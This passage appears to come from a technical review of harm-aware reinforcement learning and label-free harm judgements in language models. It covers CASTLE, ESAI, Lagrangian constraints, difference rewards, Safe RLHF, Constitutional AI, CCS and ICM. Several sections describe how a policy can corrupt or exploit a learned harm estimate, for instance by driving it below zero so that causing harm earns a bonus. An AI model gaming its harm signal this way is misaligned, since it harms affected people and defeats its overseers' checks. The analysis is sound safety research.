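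Freezing has a drawback, which appears in the results on three simulated tasks. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Spread, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents move towards a landmark while an opponent tries to work out which landmark they are heading for. Scores are averaged over 30 runs and scaled so that random play scores 0 and an expert reference scores 100.

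| Task | Best comparison method | CASTLE, task excluded from pretraining | CASTLE, pretraining includes random and intermediate play on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 78.1 | 72.4 | 88.7 |
| Spread | 86.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 |
| Adversary | 105.5 | 105.2 | 105.8 |

CASTLE scored highest on every task when its pretraining included intermediate play on that task. When pretraining excluded the task, it scored slightly or clearly below the best comparison method. In Tag and Spread, it then made predictions about which actions would bring the agent closer to relevant objects that were almost uncorrelated with the truth. Adding only random play on the task to the pretraining data did not improve the scores. Martinez and colleagues also note that predictions can degrade when a policy encounters situations that were rare in the earlier data. A frozen model cannot learn from these situations.

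CASTLE's predictions also don't show which consequences are harmful. A model may correctly predict that a predator will catch its prey, but predators receive a reward for the catch. Each policy learns from its own reward how to use the predictions, so an agent could use accurate forecasts of social consequences to harm others more effectively.

If CASTLE also recorded the other agents' returns, the simulator could supply some of the missing information. The model could then predict how much worse off the prey or the gardener would be under each action. This would be one of the signals from the previous section, and it would also assume that the simulated rewards capture what others value. Averaging the four trials could still hide harm, because gains in some trials would cancel losses in others.

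Martinez and colleagues limit the influence of mistaken social predictions by phasing out all the predictions during training. At first the predictions directly adjust the policy's preferences, but the adjustment falls to zero over 244 policy updates. Keeping it throughout training gave worse results. A penalty based on predicted harm could not safely be phased out in this way, because without it the robot would earn 5 for crossing the planted bed and 3 for going round.

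## Using the harm estimate in policy-gradient training

The usual way to train a policy with a harm estimate is to subtract λ times the estimate from the task reward and train on the result. A policy-gradient method treats the estimate as a number assigned to an action the agent has already taken, so the update doesn't depend on how that number was computed.

### The penalised gradient

Let $\hat{h}(s,a)$ be the estimated harm of action a in state s. For a task with a single choice, the expected penalised reward is

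$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big[r(s,a) - \lambda \hat{h}(s,a)\big]$$

Only the policy depends on θ, so only the policy contributes a derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big[r - \lambda\hat{h}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,(r - \lambda\hat{h})\big]$$

In longer tasks, the bracket becomes an advantage, $A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_{\hat h}(s,a)$. The second term measures how much more estimated harm follows from the action than from the policy's average behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this combination a Lagrangian advantage.

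For example, a robot that can see a planted bed might cross it half the time. Crossing has a reward advantage of +1, but its estimated harm is 2 above average. With λ = 1, its total advantage is therefore −1, and training makes the robot more likely to go around the bed. This calculation doesn't use the derivative of $\hat{h}$, so a neural network, a lookup table or a person typing in numbers would all produce the same update if they gave the same values.

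ESAI subtracts alignment regret from the reward and trains the policy on the result with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The penalty therefore reaches the policy in the same way as any other part of the reward, although Rathva and Mishra present "continuous gradient flow from predicted harm to policy parameters" as a potential advantage of ESAI over external constraints.

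The formula also shows which errors matter. If the estimator adds 10 to the harm of both crossing and going round, the advantages and the robot's behaviour don't change, but if it underestimates only the harm of crossing, the behaviour can change completely. In tasks of variable length, a constant error matters too, because a penalty at every step encourages the agent to finish early.

### When gradients pass through the estimator

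Differentiability does matter when the action is continuous and the learning method uses the slope of the estimate. Suppose the robot chooses what fraction x of its route cuts across the bed, earning 3 + 2x and causing harm of 4x². If a policy with parameters θ outputs x directly, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \left(\frac{dr}{dx} - \lambda\frac{d\hat{h}}{dx}\right)\frac{dx}{d\theta}$$

With λ = 1 and an accurate estimate, the bracket is 2 − 8x, so the robot settles at x = 0.25. It learns which way to adjust x from a single evaluation, without having to compare several values.

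A learned estimate can be more useful here than a hand-written harm function. A count of crushed plants changes only when another plant is crushed, so its slope is almost always zero. A smooth approximation to that count would fall as the robot moved further from the bed, so its slope would show that moving away helps.

However, an estimate can have accurate values and very inaccurate slopes. If the true harm is 4x² and the estimator returns 4x² + 0.05 sin(100x), its value is never wrong by more than 0.05, but its slope can be wrong by 5. Near x = 0.25 the true slope is 2, so the robot could move in the wrong direction. The error would barely affect a method that used only the values.

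A differentiable world model extends this calculation to later consequences. The model predicts the next state from the action, the estimator assigns harm to that state, and the chain rule multiplies the two slopes. Over several steps, errors in the slopes multiply too. *PIGDreamer* (2025) lists a setting of 15 imagined steps for LAMBDA, a safe-learning method. If the slope at each of 15 steps were 10 per cent too large, the product would be about four times its correct value.

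ESAI contains another route, which it calls attention gating. Before the policy chooses an action, the agent multiplies each feature of its observation z by a weight computed from its current embedding E:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(W_a E + b_a), \qquad \tilde{z} = \alpha \odot z$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. After a robot flattens some plants, for example, a larger embedding could increase the weight on the sensor that detects flower beds. The embedding then influences behaviour directly, even after training, when nobody computes a penalty. The policy gradient can also pass through $\tilde{z}$ to the weights $W_a$ and on to the network that produces E.

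This mechanism is limited because the training loop in Rathva and colleagues' paper resets the embedding to zero at the start of each episode. If every episode is a single delivery, the weights are the same on every trip, whether the bed is planted or empty. In longer episodes, the embedding carries information only about earlier steps. Rathva and colleagues also mention a risk of attention collapse. If one feature out of 64 received a weight of 0.99, the other 63 would share the remaining 0.01, and the robot could miss most of its surroundings.

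### Keeping the estimator out of the policy's objective

Once gradients can reach the estimator, they can also corrupt it. Suppose a designer trains the policy parameters θ and the estimator parameters φ together to increase the penalised reward. The gradient for the estimator is then

$$\nabla_\phi J = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \hat{h}_\phi(s,a)\big]$$

This lowers the estimated harm of whatever the agent does, regardless of the actual harm. With λ = 1 and an estimate of 4, a robot that always crosses would do worse than one that goes round. If each update lowers the estimate by 0.1, then after 20 updates the estimate is 2 and crossing is as attractive as going round. Further updates can push the estimate below zero, so the robot could eventually receive a bonus for flattening plants.

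The policy learns at the same time, which can limit the damage. If the robot stops crossing soon enough, the estimate for crossing no longer affects its reward and stops falling. This depends on whether the policy or the harm estimate changes faster, so a designer would not want to rely on it to protect the gardener's plants.

ESAI's penalty does not create this problem by itself, because the training loop stores the penalised reward as a plain number. Gradients that reach the embedding through the attention weights could still cause trouble, because they would favour whatever information helps the policy earn penalised reward, which for the robot might be the location of shortcuts. Rathva and colleagues write that policy gradients help train the embedding, but they don't specify which of these paths the gradients can take.

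A *stopped gradient* is the simplest protection. The program uses the estimator's output but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives for the policy. In the attention equation, this would let the policy learn how to use the embedding without changing what the embedding represents. With continuous actions, the designer still needs the slope of the estimate with respect to the action, so only the estimator's parameters should stay fixed during the policy update. The estimator can learn from a separate loss.

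Freezing the estimator before policy training, as CASTLE does with its world models, is stricter, but the estimator then can't learn from new situations.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose separating the two kinds of learning completely. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from expert behaviour. In its traditional form, it looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour score higher than any other policy's:

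$$\max_R \min_\pi \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(s,a)]\Big)$$

Finding the minimum requires training a new policy for each candidate reward, so the reward and the policy adapt to each other. Malomgré and Simoens instead train a model on expert data alone to score how closely a state resembles that data. A separate, adjustable function converts the score into a reward. People could then inspect and correct the reward without retraining a policy.

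This is a proposal for a research programme, illustrated in a toy world, so there is little evidence about how well it works. It also requires someone to choose experts instead of labelling harm. A record of careful drivers would contain no flattened flower beds, but it might omit a safe route that no driver had tried. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that without negative examples, the model treats unfamiliar regions as bad only because they are missing from the data.

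One of their suggestions would not deter harm that pays. To guide exploration, they add a shaping reward based on a potential Φ, which gives a value to each state:

$$F_t(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel except for the first and last potentials. If the last potential is zero, every route from the same starting state receives the same total from these terms, so crossing the bed still gives 2 more reward than going round. Malomgré and Simoens present this invariance as an advantage when the main task is acceptable, and use a hard penalty when the original policy is unsafe.

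Even with separation, the policy still affects the estimator's training data, since its actions determine which situations the estimator sees. The policy could also find and exploit cases where the estimate is too low.

### A fixed weight or a harm limit

The penalised gradient requires a value for λ, and a suitable value can vary between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. An agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return with weights up to 1 in a simulated dark room, up to 10 in two other environments and up to 30 in another two.

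A designer may find it easier to specify a limit d on average harm. Training can then adjust λ, which in this role is called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\hat h}(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $J_{\hat h}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected estimated harm and η is a step size.

The robot that can't see the bed shows why this can be unstable. Crossing causes an average harm of 2. With a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 per update until it passes 1. The robot then switches to going round, harm drops to zero and λ starts to fall. If the policy adapts fully each time, the robot keeps switching between the two routes. It may meet the limit on average over training, but its final behaviour depends on when training stops. More generally, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and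 one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious.

Solving for the multiplier λ exactly doesn't help. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the best λ minimises λ(d − c). So λ is zero when the cost is below the limit and jumps to the maximum allowed value when the cost exceeds it. Adding a quadratic term, such as 0.1λ², makes the response gradual, but λ then reaches 1 only when the cost exceeds the limit by 0.2, which leaves some violation uncorrected.

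Other methods limit how fast the multiplier changes or how much it affects the objective. PIGDreamer describes an *augmented Lagrangian*, which penalises large changes from the previous multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole penalised objective by 1 + λ. For the robot beside a planted bed, going round scores 4λ − 2 higher than crossing. At λ = 100 this gap is 398, which is large enough to destabilise training. The division reduces it to 3.9.

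A cap on λ can prevent extreme updates, but if it is too low, it can fail to enforce the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the cap in a simulated drone task. Cost was about 13 times the permitted level with a cap of 2, 0.23 times that level with a cap of 5, and zero with a cap of 10.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build the limit into each policy update. Their method, CPO, uses recent data to predict how a small policy change would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change that increases predicted reward the most while keeping predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one, inside a "trust region".

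Their theory bounds how far the actual cost can exceed the limit after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useless at these settings. Practical performance is a better guide. On seven tasks in *SB-TRPO* (2025), CPO achieved safety probabilities between 0.77 and 1.0, compared with 0.45 to 0.86 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. CPO's caution was often expensive, and its reward on safe behaviour was negative in five of the seven tasks.

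When the cost is a learned estimate, these methods all limit estimated harm. If the estimate is half the true harm, the policy can cause twice as much harm as the designer intended. If the estimate collapses to zero, the limit appears to hold and the multiplier falls to zero too. A limit also requires the estimate to have known units, which is a problem for ESAI because its equations don't fix the scale of the embedding.

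### ESAI's Moral Temptation experiment

In May 2026 Rathva and Mishra published a first test of ESAI. In their Moral Temptation environment, an agent repeatedly chooses between HELP, which gives it a reward of 1 and benefits the agent's neighbours, and STEAL, which gives it a reward of 5. They trained agents with PPO, increased λ to its final value over the first 10,000 steps, and measured how often each agent chose HELP.

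| Method | λ | Entropy | Reward | HELP rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0.091 | 473 | 6.5% |
| "CPO (minimal)" | 2.0 | 0.004 | 480 | 0.35% |
| ESAI | 0.05 | 0.091 | 473 | 6.8% |
| ESAI | 0.078 | 0.004 | 480 | 5.0% |
| ESAI | 0.08 | 0.672 | 265 | 58.7% |
| ESAI, five settings | 0.085 to 10 | 0.005–0.050 | 94–96 | 100% |

Rathva and Mishra interpret the jump near λ = 0.08 as a phase transition in alignment. But any fixed penalty produces such a jump in this environment. If the penalty is $R_S$ for STEAL and $R_H$ for HELP, the agent does better by helping when

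$$1 - \lambda R_H > 5 - \lambda R_S \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda\,(R_S - R_H) > 4$$

As λ rises past the threshold, the best policy switches from always stealing to always helping. Raising λ further would make no difference, because the agent has no option more helpful than HELP. A single hand-written line that assigned 50 to STEAL and 0 to HELP would put the threshold at exactly 0.08. The 80 per cent loss of reward also follows from the payoffs of 5 and 1.

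Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. Rathva and Mishra take the high entropy at λ = 0.08 as a sign that the agent was oscillating between selfish and helpful strategies. But an agent that chose HELP with probability 0.587 at every decision would have an entropy of 0.678, close to the reported 0.672. The agent therefore seems to have been nearly indifferent at each decision, since switching between two firm strategies would give low entropy most of the time.

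The location of the threshold is harder to explain. A switch between λ = 0.08 and λ = 0.085 implies that, before multiplication by λ, the penalty for STEAL exceeded the penalty for HELP by 47 to 50. But the reported regret for STEAL is a distance of 3.63, or about 13 when squared. At λ = 0.085, these values give penalties of 0.3 and 1.1, well short of the reward gap of 4. The embedding may have grown over repeated thefts, or the code may scale the penalty differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

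The comparison with CPO is also much weaker than it looks. Rathva and Mishra report a HELP rate of 0 per cent for CPO in the abstract, rounded down from 0.35 per cent. They define this baseline as an alignment-regret penalty at λ = 2.0 "without internal alignment embeddings". Alignment regret is a distance between embeddings, so it is unclear what the baseline penalised. If the penalty had used the reported distance of 3.63, it would have been 7.3, enough to make HELP the better choice. The agent almost always acted selfishly, as one would expect if the penalty were zero or the same for both actions.

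The baseline also uses a fixed weight, whereas CPO, as Achiam and colleagues define it, limits expected cost. A designer could give STEAL a cost of 1 and allow an average cost of 0.05 per decision. A policy within this limit would choose HELP at least 95 per cent of the time. The experiment does not show whether CPO would find such a policy.

Rathva and Mishra acknowledge most of the other gaps. They ran only one or two random seeds per condition, did not compare ESAI with a simple reward penalty, and did not remove its components one at a time to see which mattered. They still conclude that the CPO result provides preliminary evidence for the full architecture, which seems too generous given how they defined the baseline.

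In Moral Temptation, an estimator only has to learn one number for STEAL and a smaller one for HELP. A more informative environment would make the same action harmful in some situations and harmless in others, such as crossing a planted or an empty garden bed, and would give the agent cues to tell them apart. The researchers could then withdraw the harm function and compare ESAI with a plain penalty in situations that neither agent had seen.

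### Assigning credit among several agents

When many agents affect the same people, each has to learn how much of the harm it caused. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* for this kind of problem. If G is a measure of how well the whole group is doing, agent i receives

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions and $c_i$ is a fixed replacement for the agent's own action. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in its action affects $D_i$ and G by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls such rewards *factored*. An agent can't increase its own reward by making the group worse off.

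Subtracting the second term removes fluctuations that the agent didn't cause. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this in a problem where each agent picks a night to visit a bar. Agents eventually reached the best group outcome with either G or a difference reward. With G alone, they needed 1,250 simulated weeks in one version of the problem and 6,500 in another, 5 times and more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward.

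Different utilities use different choices of $c_i$. The *wonderful life utility* removes the agent's action, or everything the action affects. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that the *aristocrat utility* compares the action with the agent's average action. This utility gives a clearer learning signal but is harder to compute.

To see when a difference reward equals an externality, let G be the agent's own reward $r_i$ plus everyone else's welfare W, and let $c_i$ be the default action $a_0$. Then

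$$D_i = \big[r_i(a) - r_i(a_0)\big] - \big[W(a_0) - W(a)\big]$$

The second bracket is the net loss to others compared with the default. A difference reward of this kind is therefore the agent's own reward minus its externality, with λ = 1, apart from a constant. This holds only if G includes everyone affected and the calculation shows what would really have happened under the default. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that the wonderful life utility fits this description only loosely, because it sets the affected parts of the world to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Unlike the measure of expected harm, the second bracket lets one person's gain cancel another's loss.

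The following table compares several training signals for a robot that crosses a planted bed half the time. The default is going round.

| Training signal | Crossing | Going round | Advantage of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own reward | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Own reward minus what going round would have earned | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Robot's reward plus gardener's welfare | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Difference reward | −2 | 0 | −1 |
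| Own reward minus estimated harm, λ = 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Adding the gardener's welfare reverses the sign of the advantage. Subtracting a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the same amount comes off both actions. In policy-gradient terms, the subtracted quantity is a *baseline* b, and its average contribution to the gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

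Foerster and colleagues use such a baseline in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), a method known as COMA. A central network estimates the team's return for each joint action. To judge one agent's choice, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average return over the actions that agent might have taken:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q(s, a', a_{-i})$$

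The robot's advantage for crossing is −1 if the team's return includes the gardener and +1 if it includes only the robot. In the second case, COMA helps the robot learn more efficiently to flatten her plants. Rathva and colleagues are therefore right that COMA's counterfactuals reduce variance but do not themselves predict or prevent harm.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to luck in the environment. The method takes one observed trajectory and predicts how it would have unfolded under other actions with the same randomness. The return from each version is part of the baseline for the others. If a storm damages the garden on the morning of a delivery, the storm appears in every version, so its effect cancels out when the method compares them.

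Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average if the counterfactuals come exactly from any causal model that fits the environment's transition probabilities, even if it isn't the true one. Measuring harm requires much more, because the choice between causal models that fit the same data can determine the harm estimate, whereas for a baseline it affects only the variance. A learned counterfactual model can also introduce bias, which they bound in terms of the model's prediction error.

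The variance falls when luck alone matters much more than its interaction with the agent's actions. With groups of four trajectories, the result guarantees lower variance than independent simulations if the standard deviation due to luck alone is at least 3.8 times a similar measure of the interaction.

In one experiment, several agents shared a single reward, so each agent's signal included the effects of everyone else's mistakes. Standard policy-gradient methods got worse quickly as the number of agents grew. With exact counterfactuals, the new method learned better policies, but it needed three extra simulations per agent for every update. With a learned counterfactual model, it no longer needed those simulations and outperformed the alternatives for the same number of real interactions.

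They also tested the method on Chrome's dinosaur game, where an agent jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The agent hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles with learned models, compared with 7.9 per cent with independent simulations. The second figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the 15 runs, so a few failed runs probably explain much of the difference. In all these experiments, the return measured only task performance.

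### Payments between agents

A difference reward requires someone to include the gardener's welfare in G. If the gardener is a learning agent, she could instead reward the robot for avoiding her plants. Jiachen Yang and colleagues developed a method for this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). Each agent learns both a policy and a function that gives rewards to other agents. It adjusts the function by working out how the rewards would change the recipients' next policy updates, and how those changes would affect its own return. Here a gradient does pass through a learning process, namely the recipient's policy update.

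This resembles the bargaining that Coase described. On a planted day, for example, the gardener could pay the robot 3 to go round. A tax of 4 on crossing would lead the robot to make the same choice, but the robot would pay for any damage it caused. If the gardener pays the robot, nobody else has to estimate her loss, but she bears the cost of preventing it.

Payments can also cause harm. A customer in a hurry could pay the robot to cross a flower bed, and the gardener would have to outbid the customer to save her plants. A robot that earns 3 for sparing a flower bed also has a reason to plan its deliveries past as many flower beds as possible, whereas a tax on crossing gives it no such reason.

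## Labelled and label-free harm judgements in language models

Few of the experiments described so far compare a label-free harm estimate with one trained on labels. Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have tried both approaches on similar models and sometimes on the same data. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, during *pretraining*. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and they normally use harm labels at this stage. Researchers have tried several methods of replacing those labels with judgements that the pretrained model can already make.

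### How Safe RLHF turns judgements into costs

Developers commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and policy-gradient training then increases the predicted reward. If people give only one overall preference, it has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

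Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a full answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a *cost model*, C. For a pair in which the annotator ranked response $y_w$ as more harmful than $y_l$, its loss is

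$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

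Suppose the model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If the model added 3 to both costs, the ranking term would stay the same, but the term for the safe response would rise to 2.13. Rankings alone therefore determine only differences in cost. The safety marks fix the zero point, without which a limit on cost has no clear meaning.

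Dai and colleagues then trained the assistant to maximise reward while keeping average cost below a limit, using a weight on cost, λ, that adjusts during training. They would have preferred to limit the cost of each response, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

They applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and added prompts from deliberate attacks after the first round. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons with the original model, the trained model's rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and GPT-4 judged that all seven gave a worse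 combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The labels were noisy, so a label-free method doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with them. Annotators agreed 66.53 per cent of the time on safety and 69.00 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The cost models from the three rounds correctly ranked 74 to 76 per cent of test pairs and correctly classified 85 to 96 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe.

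Later methods have mostly changed how the procedure uses cost to constrain the model, rather than where its judgements of harm come from. Among those listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that also process images.

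### Labels that a model writes from principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, changed the source of the harm judgements by writing roughly ten principles in ordinary language and having a model apply them.

In the first stage, a model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt that invites harm. It then criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and then advises against breaking in. Bai and colleagues train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this new model produces two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chooses the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues train a preference model on these choices and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

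The choices are still explicit harm labels, although a model produced them. Besides the principles, people wrote a few worked examples and the prompts that invite harm, and they provided all the labels for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could choose the better response in 438 pairs that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Larger models did so more often, and reasoning step by step helped them further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

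Crowdworkers also preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness. But the two sets of judgements followed different standards. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while the later ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the improvement may come from the new standard rather than from better judgement by the model. Even so, the method has a practical advantage, because a designer can change the standard by editing a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

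### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid outside judgements. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks inside a model for a representation of truth. If it worked, one could use it to answer a question such as "Does crossing the planted bed harm the gardener?", although they tested it on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense.

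For each yes–no question, CCS creates one statement that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". It runs both through the model and records the *activations*, the numbers inside the network, at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". A *probe*, which is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

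$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

where $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term measures consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, because one of the statements should be false.

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
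|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The confidence term penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5, and the consistency term penalises one that labels every statement false. With both terms, the best options are the first two rows, which give opposite answers.

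Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2 per cent, and a similar probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. CCS was also less sensitive to misleading context. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

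These results depend on knowing which of the first two rows is correct. The loss doesn't determine this, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They suggest that logical conjunctions could in principle identify the correct row without labels, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are. Otherwise someone has to supply one bit of information.

### Arbitrary features with the same loss

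Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the problem goes much further than the sign. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 if the question mentions flowers. Suppose a probe gives h to the "Yes" statement and 1 − h to the "No" statement. Its loss is

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

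This probe has the lowest possible loss, although it only detects flowers. A second theorem covers probes that are not fully confident. For any probe and any yes–no rule, there is another probe that follows the rule and has the same loss under a slightly corrected loss function.

The theorems don't prove that training will find such probes, or that a simple probe can represent every rule. They do show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth in particular. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

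The experiments tested this with several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS no longer predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

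A subtler test involved classifying texts by topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and left out her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the models did represent the right information, but searching for consistency was not enough to find it.

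The same problem would affect a search for harm. A language model has read text by gardeners who treasure wildflowers and by neighbours who call the same flowers weeds. Each person's opinions about harm can be consistent, so a consistency check can't determine whose opinions to use. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more elaborate consistency checks to have this problem too, because a capable model needs to represent what many people believe.

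They also found that CCS made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use logical consistency. This suggests that much of CCS's success came from comparing paired statements rather than from its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which can remove some distracting features, but the most prominent remaining feature may still be the wrong one.

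### Searching for coherent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, made more use of what a model has learned from pretraining. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It scores a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I$$

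where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, P is the probability the pretrained model gives to that label, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from the others.

The paper illustrates this with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. Ruling out contradictions leaves four possible sets of labels. One is fully correct, one is fully reversed, and two are mixed, for example favouring honesty but also cheating. The contradiction rule doesn't distinguish between these sets, but a pretrained model gives the correct one a higher probability because it has learned how people use the word "harmless".

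ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that the search can escape a poor starting point.

The most relevant comparison with human labels used Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from different sources and compared the results with the majority view of four annotators. For CCS, the table gives its probe's accuracy.

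| Source of judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One human annotator per comparison | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| CCS, best layer and better of the two signs | 53.0% |

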